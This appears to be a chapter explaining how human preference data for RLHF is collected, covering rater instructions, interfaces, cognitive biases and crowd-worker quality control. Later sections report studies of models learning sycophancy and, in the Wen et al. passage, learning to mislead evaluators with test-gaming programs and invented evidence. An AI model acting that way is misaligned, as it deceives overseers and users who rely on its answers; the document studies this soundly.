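
Stiennon and colleagues told workers to consider six qualities of a summary: whether it captured the essence of the post, was clear, was accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched the post's style. Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more. The researchers told workers that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

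The researchers also had workers read each summary before seeing the original post. Workers wrote down what they took the summary to mean, called a "naive interpretation", then read the post and compared the summaries. Someone who already knows the story can fill in what a summary leaves out, so reading the summary first exposes ambiguities she would otherwise miss. It also puts her in the position of the summary's intended reader. Writing the interpretation, like supplying keywords in the Wikipedia task, requires her to think about the text before giving an opinion, though the researchers did not publish a comparison with workers who skipped this step.

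Anthropic's researchers relied more on workers' own intuitions about "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that a more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. They still told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and linked to a page of advanced instructions with examples of good and bad replies. One example was a request for the price of a flight. The researchers called an exact figure a terrible reply, because the model could not look up prices, and preferred a reply that admitted this and gave a rough estimate.

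The same page included an instruction to be suspicious of any web address the model gave. But the researchers found that workers often preferred replies with broken addresses, and had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Telling workers to check something is evidently not enough if they can finish the task without doing it.

The researchers told workers who were trying to provoke the model to choose the more harmful of two replies. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to get worse. This worked well for finding bad behaviour but did little to show the model how to respond well to provocation. The researchers believed it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

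A short instruction leaves workers to decide what matters most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are tired and cannot concentrate. A good reply might be accurate, refer the person to a doctor and avoid frightening them, but these aims can conflict. One worker may prefer a reply that lists possible illnesses, while another prefers one that calmly suggests seeing a doctor. The data record which reply each worker chose but not why. Buyl and colleagues argue that this gives workers too much unexamined power over what the model learns.

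How much the instructions should decide depends on whose preferences the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this as "extension", because the workers extend the designers' judgement, and places the summary project in the same category. In such projects, the instructions should settle as many conflicts as possible. A developer who wants to learn what the public thinks should leave those conflicts for the workers to settle, since workers following detailed instructions would only repeat the developer's opinion. The workers still need to understand the question in the same way.

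### What kind of answer to ask for

Requesters also have to decide what workers can say about a pair of answers. The simplest option is to have them pick A or B. This is quick and easy to explain, but it records an obvious preference and a guess the same way.

A graded scale records how confident or strong a worker's preference is. Workers in the summary project used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Anthropic's workers also rated the strength of their preferences, but its researchers discarded the weakest and treated the rest as equal. The summary results suggest that this may have wasted useful data, although the tasks were different.

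The main problem with scales is that people use them differently, which is why Ziegler and colleagues had given up ratings from 1 to 10. Stiennon and colleagues set a separate threshold for each worker, above which they expected the worker's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only comparisons above these thresholds when choosing between reward models. Requesters should also say what the scale measures, because "strength" could mean either how much better an answer is or how sure the worker is. A worker can be certain that one answer is slightly better, or only suspect that it is much better.

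Some interfaces allow ties. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback interfaces, including one from an early RLHF project in which people watched pairs of video clips. They could choose the left or right clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". Having both of the last two options is useful because it separates clips that people consider about equally good from clips they don't know how to compare.

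Without a tie option, workers have to choose even between answers they consider equal. This adds noise but no bias, provided that they choose at random and do not, for example, pick the longer or more confident answer. For example, suppose a worker considers the answers equal in the pair from the first section, where the Bradley-Terry reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning. If the requester records a tie as half a win for each, the training target is 0.5 and the adjustment narrows the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. If the worker has to choose and tosses a coin, the adjustment is equally likely to widen the gap by 0.20 or narrow it by 0.80, which again averages to a narrowing of 0.30. A tie button removes the noise but gives workers an easy way to avoid difficult comparisons.

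Workers read less when they rank several answers at once than when they compare each pair separately. InstructGPT's workers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. These comparisons are not independent, because a worker who misreads one of nine answers could get as many as eight pairs wrong. Shi explains that OpenAI's researchers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together because treating such closely related comparisons as separate examples made the model more likely to overfit, or learn the details of its training data too closely.

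Requesters can ask for one overall judgement or a separate one for each quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained on overall comparisons but also had workers score some summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant, and capped accuracy at 5 if a summary contained anything not in the post. The separate scores showed that training on human feedback had improved coverage in particular, which an overall preference could not have revealed.

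One of their difficult examples shows why the qualities need to be weighed against each other. A woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having problems with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four workers chose the first summary and three chose the second. Separate scores for accuracy and coverage could have shown the researchers whether the workers disagreed about the facts or about which quality mattered more. But separate scores take longer, and someone still has to decide how to combine them.

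Comparisons are only one form of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and described alternatives such as demonstrations, corrections and written comments. These let people express more, but developers must still turn them into something a model can learn from. In the later part of its project, Anthropic turned corrections into comparisons by letting some workers edit a reply and recording the edited version as better than the original.

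### Interfaces that help people compare

Shi argues that alignment researchers usually treat the interface as an implementation detail. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether a better interface would improve the data.

Long answers are hard to compare because a reader has to keep both in mind. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface shows the claims in two lists, fades those that seem less relevant to the question, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Workers can still read the full text.

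The researchers tested DxHF with 160 people on Prolific, each of whom made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF. The gain grew to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their answers. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

The improvement was statistically significant, but "accuracy" here means agreement with the choices recorded in Anthropic's published data. Crowdworkers made those choices, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The new interface may have helped people judge better, or it may have led them to notice the same things as the earlier workers. The test also used only ten pairs of answers, and the researchers removed questions that required specialist knowledge, where help might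 be most valuable.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce bias by emphasising some claims over others, and that their design does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without getting an overall impression of the text. DxHF therefore seems better suited to factual answers than to poems or condolence letters.

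In the second experiment, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to get more comparisons from each minute of work. For *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they had people train a simulated one-legged robot to hop. Their interface arranged short clips of the robot's movements in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. Users could pick two groups of clips and say which was better, and the software turned each choice into several pairwise comparisons.

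Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes using this interface and 21 minutes comparing single clips. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single clips. The researchers could count errors because they had given a precise instruction to judge movement to the right first and use the height of the robot's centre to decide near-ties. The robots trained on group comparisons scored 61% higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people.

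More preferences do not necessarily provide more information, since one decision about two groups produces many similar pairs. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave each method the same number of preferences in a separate simulation, group comparisons chosen by the software did worse than ordinary pairs, while those that imitated a person exploring the chart did somewhat better. Participants found the interface more mentally demanding, and the researchers doubted that it would work for the much larger range of language model outputs. People can also watch several clips of a robot much faster than they can read several essays.

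### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email of at most 80 words cancelling a gym membership, and mentions that the contract requires 30 days' notice. Answer A is friendly and 70 words long but ends the membership today. Answer B is blunt and 95 words long but gives the correct notice. The instruction to workers is "Choose the better response."

One worker picks A because it reads well and is short enough. Another picks B because the user could send A and still owe a month's fees. Both have followed the instruction, and the requester cannot tell whether they disagree about what matters or whether the first worker simply missed the notice period. A more useful version would be:

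> List what the user asked for, and mark which items each answer provides. Then choose the answer that would serve the user better if they used it without changes. Mistakes that could cost the user money or cause harm matter most, then other missed requirements, then style. Choose "about equal" if no difference would matter to the user, or "cannot judge" if you do not know enough to decide. In one sentence, name the difference that decided your choice.

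The requester can check the list, as with the questions about references and images in the Wikipedia task, and a worker who completes it will probably notice that the notice period is missing. The next sentence replaces "better" with a test that workers can apply, and under the order of priorities, B wins in this case. With the last two sentences, workers can report a tie separately from not knowing the answer, and the requester can examine their reasons when they disagree.

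The new version still needs a pilot. Some workers might list politeness as a requirement because people expect it in an email, while others list only what the user wrote. The requester would have to choose between these readings and add an example to the instructions. The pilot would also show how much longer the task now takes, so the requester can raise pay to match.

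## Shortcuts raters take when quality is hard to judge

A worker who understands the question may still not do the checking it requires. Spotting the wrong notice period in an email takes a few seconds, but finding out whether a medical answer is correct could take an hour. A worker paid for a few minutes will probably judge the answer by something easier to see, such as how thorough or confident it looks. RLHF can then train the chatbot to give answers that look that way, whether or not they are right.

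### Answers that are good enough

Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing, which means settling for a satisfactory answer instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, expected people to do it more when a question was difficult, when they had little interest in it, and when they were tired towards the end of an interview.

They tested this on a 1980 American survey that asked people to rate how important it was for children to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. Some may really have thought the qualities equally important. But removing people who barely varied their ratings moved the correlation between valuing conformity and valuing self-direction from −0.12 to as low as −0.47, so satisficing had done more than add random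 error. Parents were expected to vary their ratings more than other people, since they presumably cared more about the subject, but they did not.

A worker choosing between two chatbot answers cannot rate everything the same, but she can pick the longer answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that workers' inconsistencies in two RLHF preference datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being purely random.

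### Biases that crowd work researchers had measured

Crowd work researchers usually blamed poor labels on cheating or lack of skill. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, added cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that people make even when they are trying. Workers on Mechanical Turk decided whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and with a plain interface they matched expert labels about 80% of the time. Eickhoff then changed the interface in four ways:

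- **Missing information.** The screen showed three extra facts about each document, including a meaningless random number called the "k-Index". Workers called 59% of documents relevant when these facts were present, but only 44% when the screen listed them as "unknown".
- **Anchoring.** Workers first had to guess from the extra facts alone, then saw the document and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once.
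- **Following the crowd.** Showing how earlier workers had voted lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%.
- **Decoys.** Workers ranked three documents. An irrelevant document came first 12% of the time when the third document was unrelated to it, and 35% of the time when the third was a similar but worse one.

The decoy result matters for RLHF projects that ask workers to rank several answers at once, as InstructGPT's did. Having many options may itself be a problem. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) found that people favored answers near the top of a list more strongly when there were many to choose from.

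Eickhoff also trained search systems on the labels and measured how well they put relevant documents first. For news articles, one system scored 0.38 with expert labels, 0.32 with labels from the plain interface and 0.24 with labels from the four altered interfaces. A standard method that needed no training scored 0.25, so training on the biased labels gave no benefit. Eickhoff had combined these labels by majority vote, which evidently did not remove the biases. However, the altered interfaces were designed to provoke errors, so these figures do not show how much the biases affect ordinary tasks.

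*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) lists 12 questions for requesters to ask about a task before posting it. Several apply directly to comparing chatbot answers, including whether an irrelevant feature could stand out (salience bias), whether workers could favour what they like (the affect heuristic), and whether their impression of one thing could influence their judgement of another (the halo effect).

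Draws and colleagues examined 27 studies from a leading crowdsourcing conference. Without rerunning the studies, they judged that salience bias could have affected 25 of them and the halo effect 21. Only eight of the studies had considered any cognitive bias. RLHF researchers who overlooked cognitive bias were doing much the same as most crowdsourcing specialists.

### How training amplifies a shortcut

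Suppose two answers are equally correct but one flatters the user, and workers choose the flattering one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a difference in scores of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of the third step of RLHF:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

ρ(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, r(y) is the answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. ∝ means "is proportional to".

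If the original model wrote each answer half the time and β is 1, the trained model will flatter the user 55% of the time, as often as workers preferred it. If β is 0.1, the difference in scores counts ten times as much and the model will flatter the user 88% of the time. With no penalty, it would always flatter the user. Real training falls short of this ideal, and many other features affect the scores, but a slight preference that workers share can become a strong tendency in the model without anyone making a further mistake.

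Because a language model writes new answers, whereas Eickhoff's search systems could only rank existing documents, training can lead it to produce whatever the reward model overvalues.

### Summaries that copied

Before Ziegler and colleagues trained their model on human choices, 10% of its news summaries began with the first three words of the article. After training, 78% did, and the model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit posts.

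Workers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. But they chose the first three sentences of the source text, copied by a program, over the model's summaries in 60% of comparisons for news and 55% for Reddit.

Copying made summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the copied summaries were accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. They had told workers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. But the accuracy advantage does not explain why workers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some workers mainly checked for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They did not test this explanation, and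 their quality checks had not detected such a shortcut.

Crowd work research had already described workers who save time this way, like the hurried Wikipedia raters. The difference here was that the model learned to produce what its raters were checking for almost every time.

### Longer answers

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone. They trained models on three sets of preferences: the WebGPT comparisons, votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and computer-generated preferences between replies in a dialogue. With the WebGPT data, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

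The researchers grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward model's scores had improved within each group. This improvement within groups accounted for only 2% of the total improvement for WebGPT, 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred answers from ordinary RLHF (58%). The judges were not simply picking the longer text, since the longest of eight answers from the original model was longer than the length-trained answers but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspected that training for length had also made the answers more descriptive.

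Workers may be only slightly responsible for reward models' preference for longer answers. WebGPT's workers spent about ten minutes on each comparison and chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer helped, the reward model's accuracy in predicting workers' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The model had apparently relied on length because it had learned little else about quality. Crowd work researchers already knew that a conspicuous feature could sway workers, but a model that exaggerated workers' slight preference was a new problem.

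Longer answers may be better because they contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers can account for this by comparing answers of similar length, or by rewriting an answer so that only one feature changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes rewriting vague answers to make them more specific while keeping them about the same length.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests language models used as judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer has padding that adds nothing. In the other, the longer answer is complete and the shorter one has been cut off. A judge that relied only on length would choose the longer answer in both. Three of the five models tended to choose the padded answer, and they also chose the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

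By 2026, reward models' length bias no longer always favoured longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, and one picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was wordy. Developers may have overcorrected, although results on maths problems may not apply to other questions.

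Reward models can also exploit features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs. Correcting for them one at a time may not be enough, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this redirects training towards other biases.

### Confidence and hedging

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of workers on Prolific mark specific errors in language models' answers while another group rated overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take more effort to find.

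The researchers also included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check. Workers rated these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. An attention check will not catch this halo effect, because it occurs even when workers are paying attention.

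In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious. They then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves, to find out whether confident answers were more accurate. Workers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was larger for confident answers and smaller for cautious ones. Workers found more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels were not fully independent.

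Complicated language was less misleading. Workers gave complex answers higher ratings too, but the researchers found that these really did contain fewer factual errors.

Raters' bias toward confident-sounding answers was predictable from earlier work. Hosking and colleagues cited research on the shortcuts crowd workers take, and linguists had long studied how a speaker's style affects trust. The evidence that RLHF amplifies the bias is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than other models whose answers workers rated equally good, but it also differed from them in other ways.

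Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged in reply to a simple question, saying that there was no single answer when there clearly was one. They suspected that this was partly because they had told workers to reward humility about what the model knew. A worker needs to know the answer to judge whether caution is justified, but anyone can spot a phrase such as "it depends". Kittur and colleagues had already blamed poor work on poor task design, but here training may also have made the model hedge on questions where the instruction was not meant to apply.

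### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the origins of sycophancy in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and used these features to predict which answer workers had chosen. Estimating each feature's effect while holding the others constant partly separates agreement from quality. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and workers also favoured truthful answers, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than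 about six percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that explained the mistake and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they chose the sycophantic answer because they could not tell it was wrong, not because it flattered them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, preferring the sycophantic answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

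Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with this reward model, but the language model was already sycophantic beforehand. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence of amplification is observational and does not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training algorithm.

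Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined Anthropic's data, votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user minus how often they chose the one that agreed less.

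| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly preferred agreement, and much of that preference was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, where people vote on replies to their own questions, they strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral or personal claims. This may be because the replies agreed with the voters themselves, but the datasets also differ in their questions and models.

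Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of sycophancy. Placing a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. Better preference data would therefore not eliminate the problem, although even a weak preference in the data can matter if training amplifies it.

Crowd work researchers had described a similar bias. In a pilot study by Draws and colleagues, workers labelled the viewpoints of search results on debated topics, and their labels correlated with their own opinions (0.27). The correlation disappeared after the researchers recruited more experienced workers and kept only results with a clear viewpoint. Chatbot developers cannot exclude difficult cases in this way, because users will still ask about them.

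### Errors that are harder to find

In the cases so far, workers overlooked errors that were already there. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human feedback also makes its errors harder to find. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers knew which answers were correct. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

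| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved of them more often. With the specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so better answers cannot explain the change.

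In a pilot study for the programming test, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases and were more difficult to read. When answering questions, it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

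Crowd work researchers had studied workers who deliberately tried to get past a requester's checks. In this case the workers checked the model's output, and the model learned to get past their checks without anyone intending it.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that time pressure makes people more prone to cognitive biases. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and evaluators with more time might have caught many of the errors. Under this limit, they missed them even though most of those who judged the questions were teachers, writers, editors or students, all had practised on examples, and they earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

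## Selecting, training and checking workers

Unlike the well-prepared evaluators in that last experiment, some workers guess, misread the instructions or don't know enough about the subject. Requesters therefore screen workers before the work starts, train those they hire, and check the labels as they arrive. Crowd work researchers studied all three methods, mostly on tasks with a known right answer.

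### Approval rates and entry tests

The easiest filter to use on Mechanical Turk was the approval rate. A requester could set a minimum in seconds, which kept out people whose work other requesters had often rejected. But because approval was the default, a worker could have a rate of 99% and still be bad at judging medical answers. The minimum also held back newcomers, who might need months to qualify for better tasks. Daniel and colleagues cite research in which having workers review one another's work measured reputation better than conventional methods did.

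An entry test measures the skill the requester needs. In 2023, researchers at Peking University were collecting preference data on the safety and helpfulness of chatbot answers. The labelling company they had hired started with about 200 candidates and kept 70, each of whom had matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. Such a test screens out people who lack the skill or have not read the instructions, but not those who concentrate for the test and relax afterwards. It also takes up the time of candidates who don't get the job.

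### Feedback during the work

Most workers on Mechanical Turk learned only whether a requester had accepted their work, often days later, after they had moved on to other work. *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) tested whether quicker and more detailed feedback would help. Each worker wrote reviews of six products they owned, for $1.50 in total. One group got no feedback. Workers in the second group checked each of their reviews against a list of what a good review does, such as comparing the product with others. For the third group, a member of the research team filled in the same list for each review while the worker wrote the next one. The second and third groups could then revise their reviews.

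The researcher rated every review without knowing which group it came from. Both kinds of feedback led to better reviews than no feedback, and workers who received either kind improved from one review to the next. Dow and colleagues found no overall difference in quality between self-assessment and the expert's comments, though they had expected the expert's comments to help more. Workers did revise more after hearing from the expert.

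The researcher judged the reviews with the same list, so some of the improvement may have come from workers learning what scored well on it. The results also cover only 105 of the 207 people who wrote reviews. If the others dropped out, the three groups may no longer have been comparable.

Expert feedback was time-consuming. Rating all the reviews took about 60 hours. The third group alone would have needed roughly a third of that, or 20 hours, for some 35 people who earned about $50 between them. Self-assessment required almost nothing from the requester, though the workers did the extra checking for the same $1.50. Daniel and colleagues describe two other teaching methods that worked well: showing workers examples by experts, and having them check other people's answers.

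OpenAI gave workers on its summary project similar feedback during their training. Such feedback corrects a misunderstanding before it affects thousands of labels, but it can't teach workers what the trainer doesn't know.

### How many gold questions are enough

Once the work has started, gold questions show how often a worker is right on items that look like all the others. Suppose a requester wants to distinguish someone who picks the right answer in 90% of two-way comparisons from someone who clicks at random. The guesser will be right half the time, so a few questions are not enough. The probability of passing is

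P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n

where n is the number of gold questions, k is the pass mark, p is the worker's probability of getting each one right, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The last column of the table is for a worker who is 90% accurate when she reads the answers but reads only half of them and guesses the rest. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%.

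| Gold questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | 90% worker passes | 70% worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 91.9% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 93.0% | 38.3% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 95.7% | 23.8% |
| 40 | 33 | under 0.1% | 95.8% | 5.5% |

A test needs at least 13 questions to keep the chances of passing a guesser and of failing a good worker each below 5%. Catching a worker who reads only half the answers takes about 40 questions, and such a worker is probably a more realistic threat than one who never reads them.

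Even a good test removes some accurate workers. If 100 of 1,000 workers are guessing and the rest are 90% accurate, the 13-question test removes about 95 guessers and 31 accurate workers, so about a quarter of the people it removes were not guessing.

The time needed to check a worker with gold questions depends on the task. If one question in ten is gold, a worker has to answer 130 questions before the requester has 13 results. That is quick if each question asks the colour of a car. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, so 130 of them would take nearly 22 hours, and by then the worker would have supplied 117 ordinary labels of unknown quality.

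Daniel and colleagues cite researchers who found writing gold questions so difficult and costly that they generated new ones automatically from answers already known to be correct. Daniel and colleagues also report that gold questions are least reliable when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of the chatbot answers in a test are harmless, a worker who marks them all harmless scores 90%. The requester can include equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers among the gold questions, but workers may then notice that harmful answers are usually tests.

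### Attention checks and the people who pass them

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will answer correctly. It takes a few seconds to answer and can be written without an expert. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues put two attention checks into a 34-question survey about workers' backgrounds and recent tasks. They paid 1,000 people 20 cents each through the platform CrowdFlower and deliberately left some of its other quality controls off.

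Of the 1,000 people checked, 432 failed at least one of the two checks. Of the 568 who passed both, 233 (41%) still gave at least one flawed answer. Five experts then classified the 665 people who had failed a check or given a flawed answer.

Gadiraju and colleagues classed nearly 60% of the workers who failed a check as fast deceivers, who typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. Among workers who passed both checks but gave flawed answers, about 65% were rule breakers, who did only part of what a question asked, such as giving fewer than the five required keywords. More than 20% were smart deceivers, who followed the format but filled it with nonsense, such as "one, two, three" for their preferred kinds of task. Some of them took care not to fail a check. A few of the workers who did fail, called gold standard preys, had given good answers to everything except the check.

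Requesters would want to treat these groups differently. Software that rejects answers with too few keywords would stop many rule breakers, and reviewing the other answers would keep gold standard preys from being wrongly rejected. Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe workers' intentions, so some of the people they called malicious may have been tired or confused.

Of the workers who gave an acceptable first answer and an unacceptable second one, more than 95% gave at least one more unacceptable answer. This is a reason to check early work closely. However, the questions came in a fixed order and the second required more writing, so the extra effort may have put people off.

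### Timing, logs and repeated questions

Fast deceivers finished soonest, so a minimum time catches many of them. Dow and colleagues used one when they paid 615 other workers two cents per review to rate the product reviews. They discarded every rating that took less than 20 seconds, which left ratings from only 408 people. A minimum time takes almost no effort to apply, but smart deceivers take longer, and anyone who knows about it can wait before clicking.

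Requesters can also log what workers do on the page, such as scrolling and clicking, and compare it with the behaviour of people who did the task well. Daniel and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy almost doubled on some tasks when researchers used records of how reliable judges behaved. Logging requires special software and monitoring people as they work. A badly chosen threshold also penalises good workers, because an expert who sees the answer at once may leave the same log as someone who isn't trying.

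Gadiraju and colleagues recommended catching smart deceivers by repeating or rephrasing a question later and checking whether the answer stayed the same. This works without a known right answer, so it is useful for preference questions. If the requester swaps the order of two chatbot answers the second time, the check also exposes workers who always click on the left. It does not catch a worker who always picks the longer answer, because that worker's choices stay consistent.

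Repeating pairs is also a weak test when the answers are close. A worker who prefers the better answer with probability 0.80 each time will repeat her choice on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for a guesser. Telling the two apart with errors of about 5% in each direction takes nearly 80 repeated pairs, and the requester pays for every pair twice.

### Review by other people

A reviewer can notice problems that automatic checks don't look for, such as a sensible choice made for a bad reason. Expert reviewers cost more than peers. Dow and colleagues paid a professional copy editor $80 for 380 assessments, or 21 cents each, about ten times what they paid other workers. Peers may be good enough for some tasks. Daniel and colleagues report that peer review was more efficient than having an arbitrator settle disagreements in a volunteer project to index family history records.

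A cheaper form of peer review is to compare each worker's answers with everyone else's. Daniel and colleagues describe one case in which researchers treated people as cheaters if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time. This can catch random clicking, but workers who make the same mistake, or who agree on their answers beforehand, will confirm one another. Workers who know they are being scored this way also have a reason to give the answer they expect others to give. Daniel and colleagues note that the method is particularly useful for collecting common knowledge. When used to collect preferences, it could hide the differences a developer wants to learn about.

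### When nobody has the right answer

Most of these methods assume that a correct answer exists. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Chai, Sun and Zhang, 2024) explains why methods designed for simple labelling fail on tasks such as translation or storytelling. These tasks have a practically unlimited range of possible answers, several of which may be acceptable, and no exact measure of success. A single score for a worker's ability is also misleading, because a worker may know a lot about one subject and little about another, and may improve with practice.

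Two careful workers may choose differently in a preference comparison because they want different things from a chatbot, and then neither choice is an error. This makes the comparison more complicated than a simple labelling task, even though the worker has only two choices.

One solution is to test only the part of the judgement with a right answer. WebGPT's researchers had workers check claims against references because they thought judging whether an answer was true would be difficult and subjective. They asked workers to mark the claims one by one, but for most of the project required this on only 10% of comparisons. Another solution is to ask workers for a short reason, as in the rewritten instruction for the gym email. Daniel and colleagues recommend this particularly for subjective tasks.

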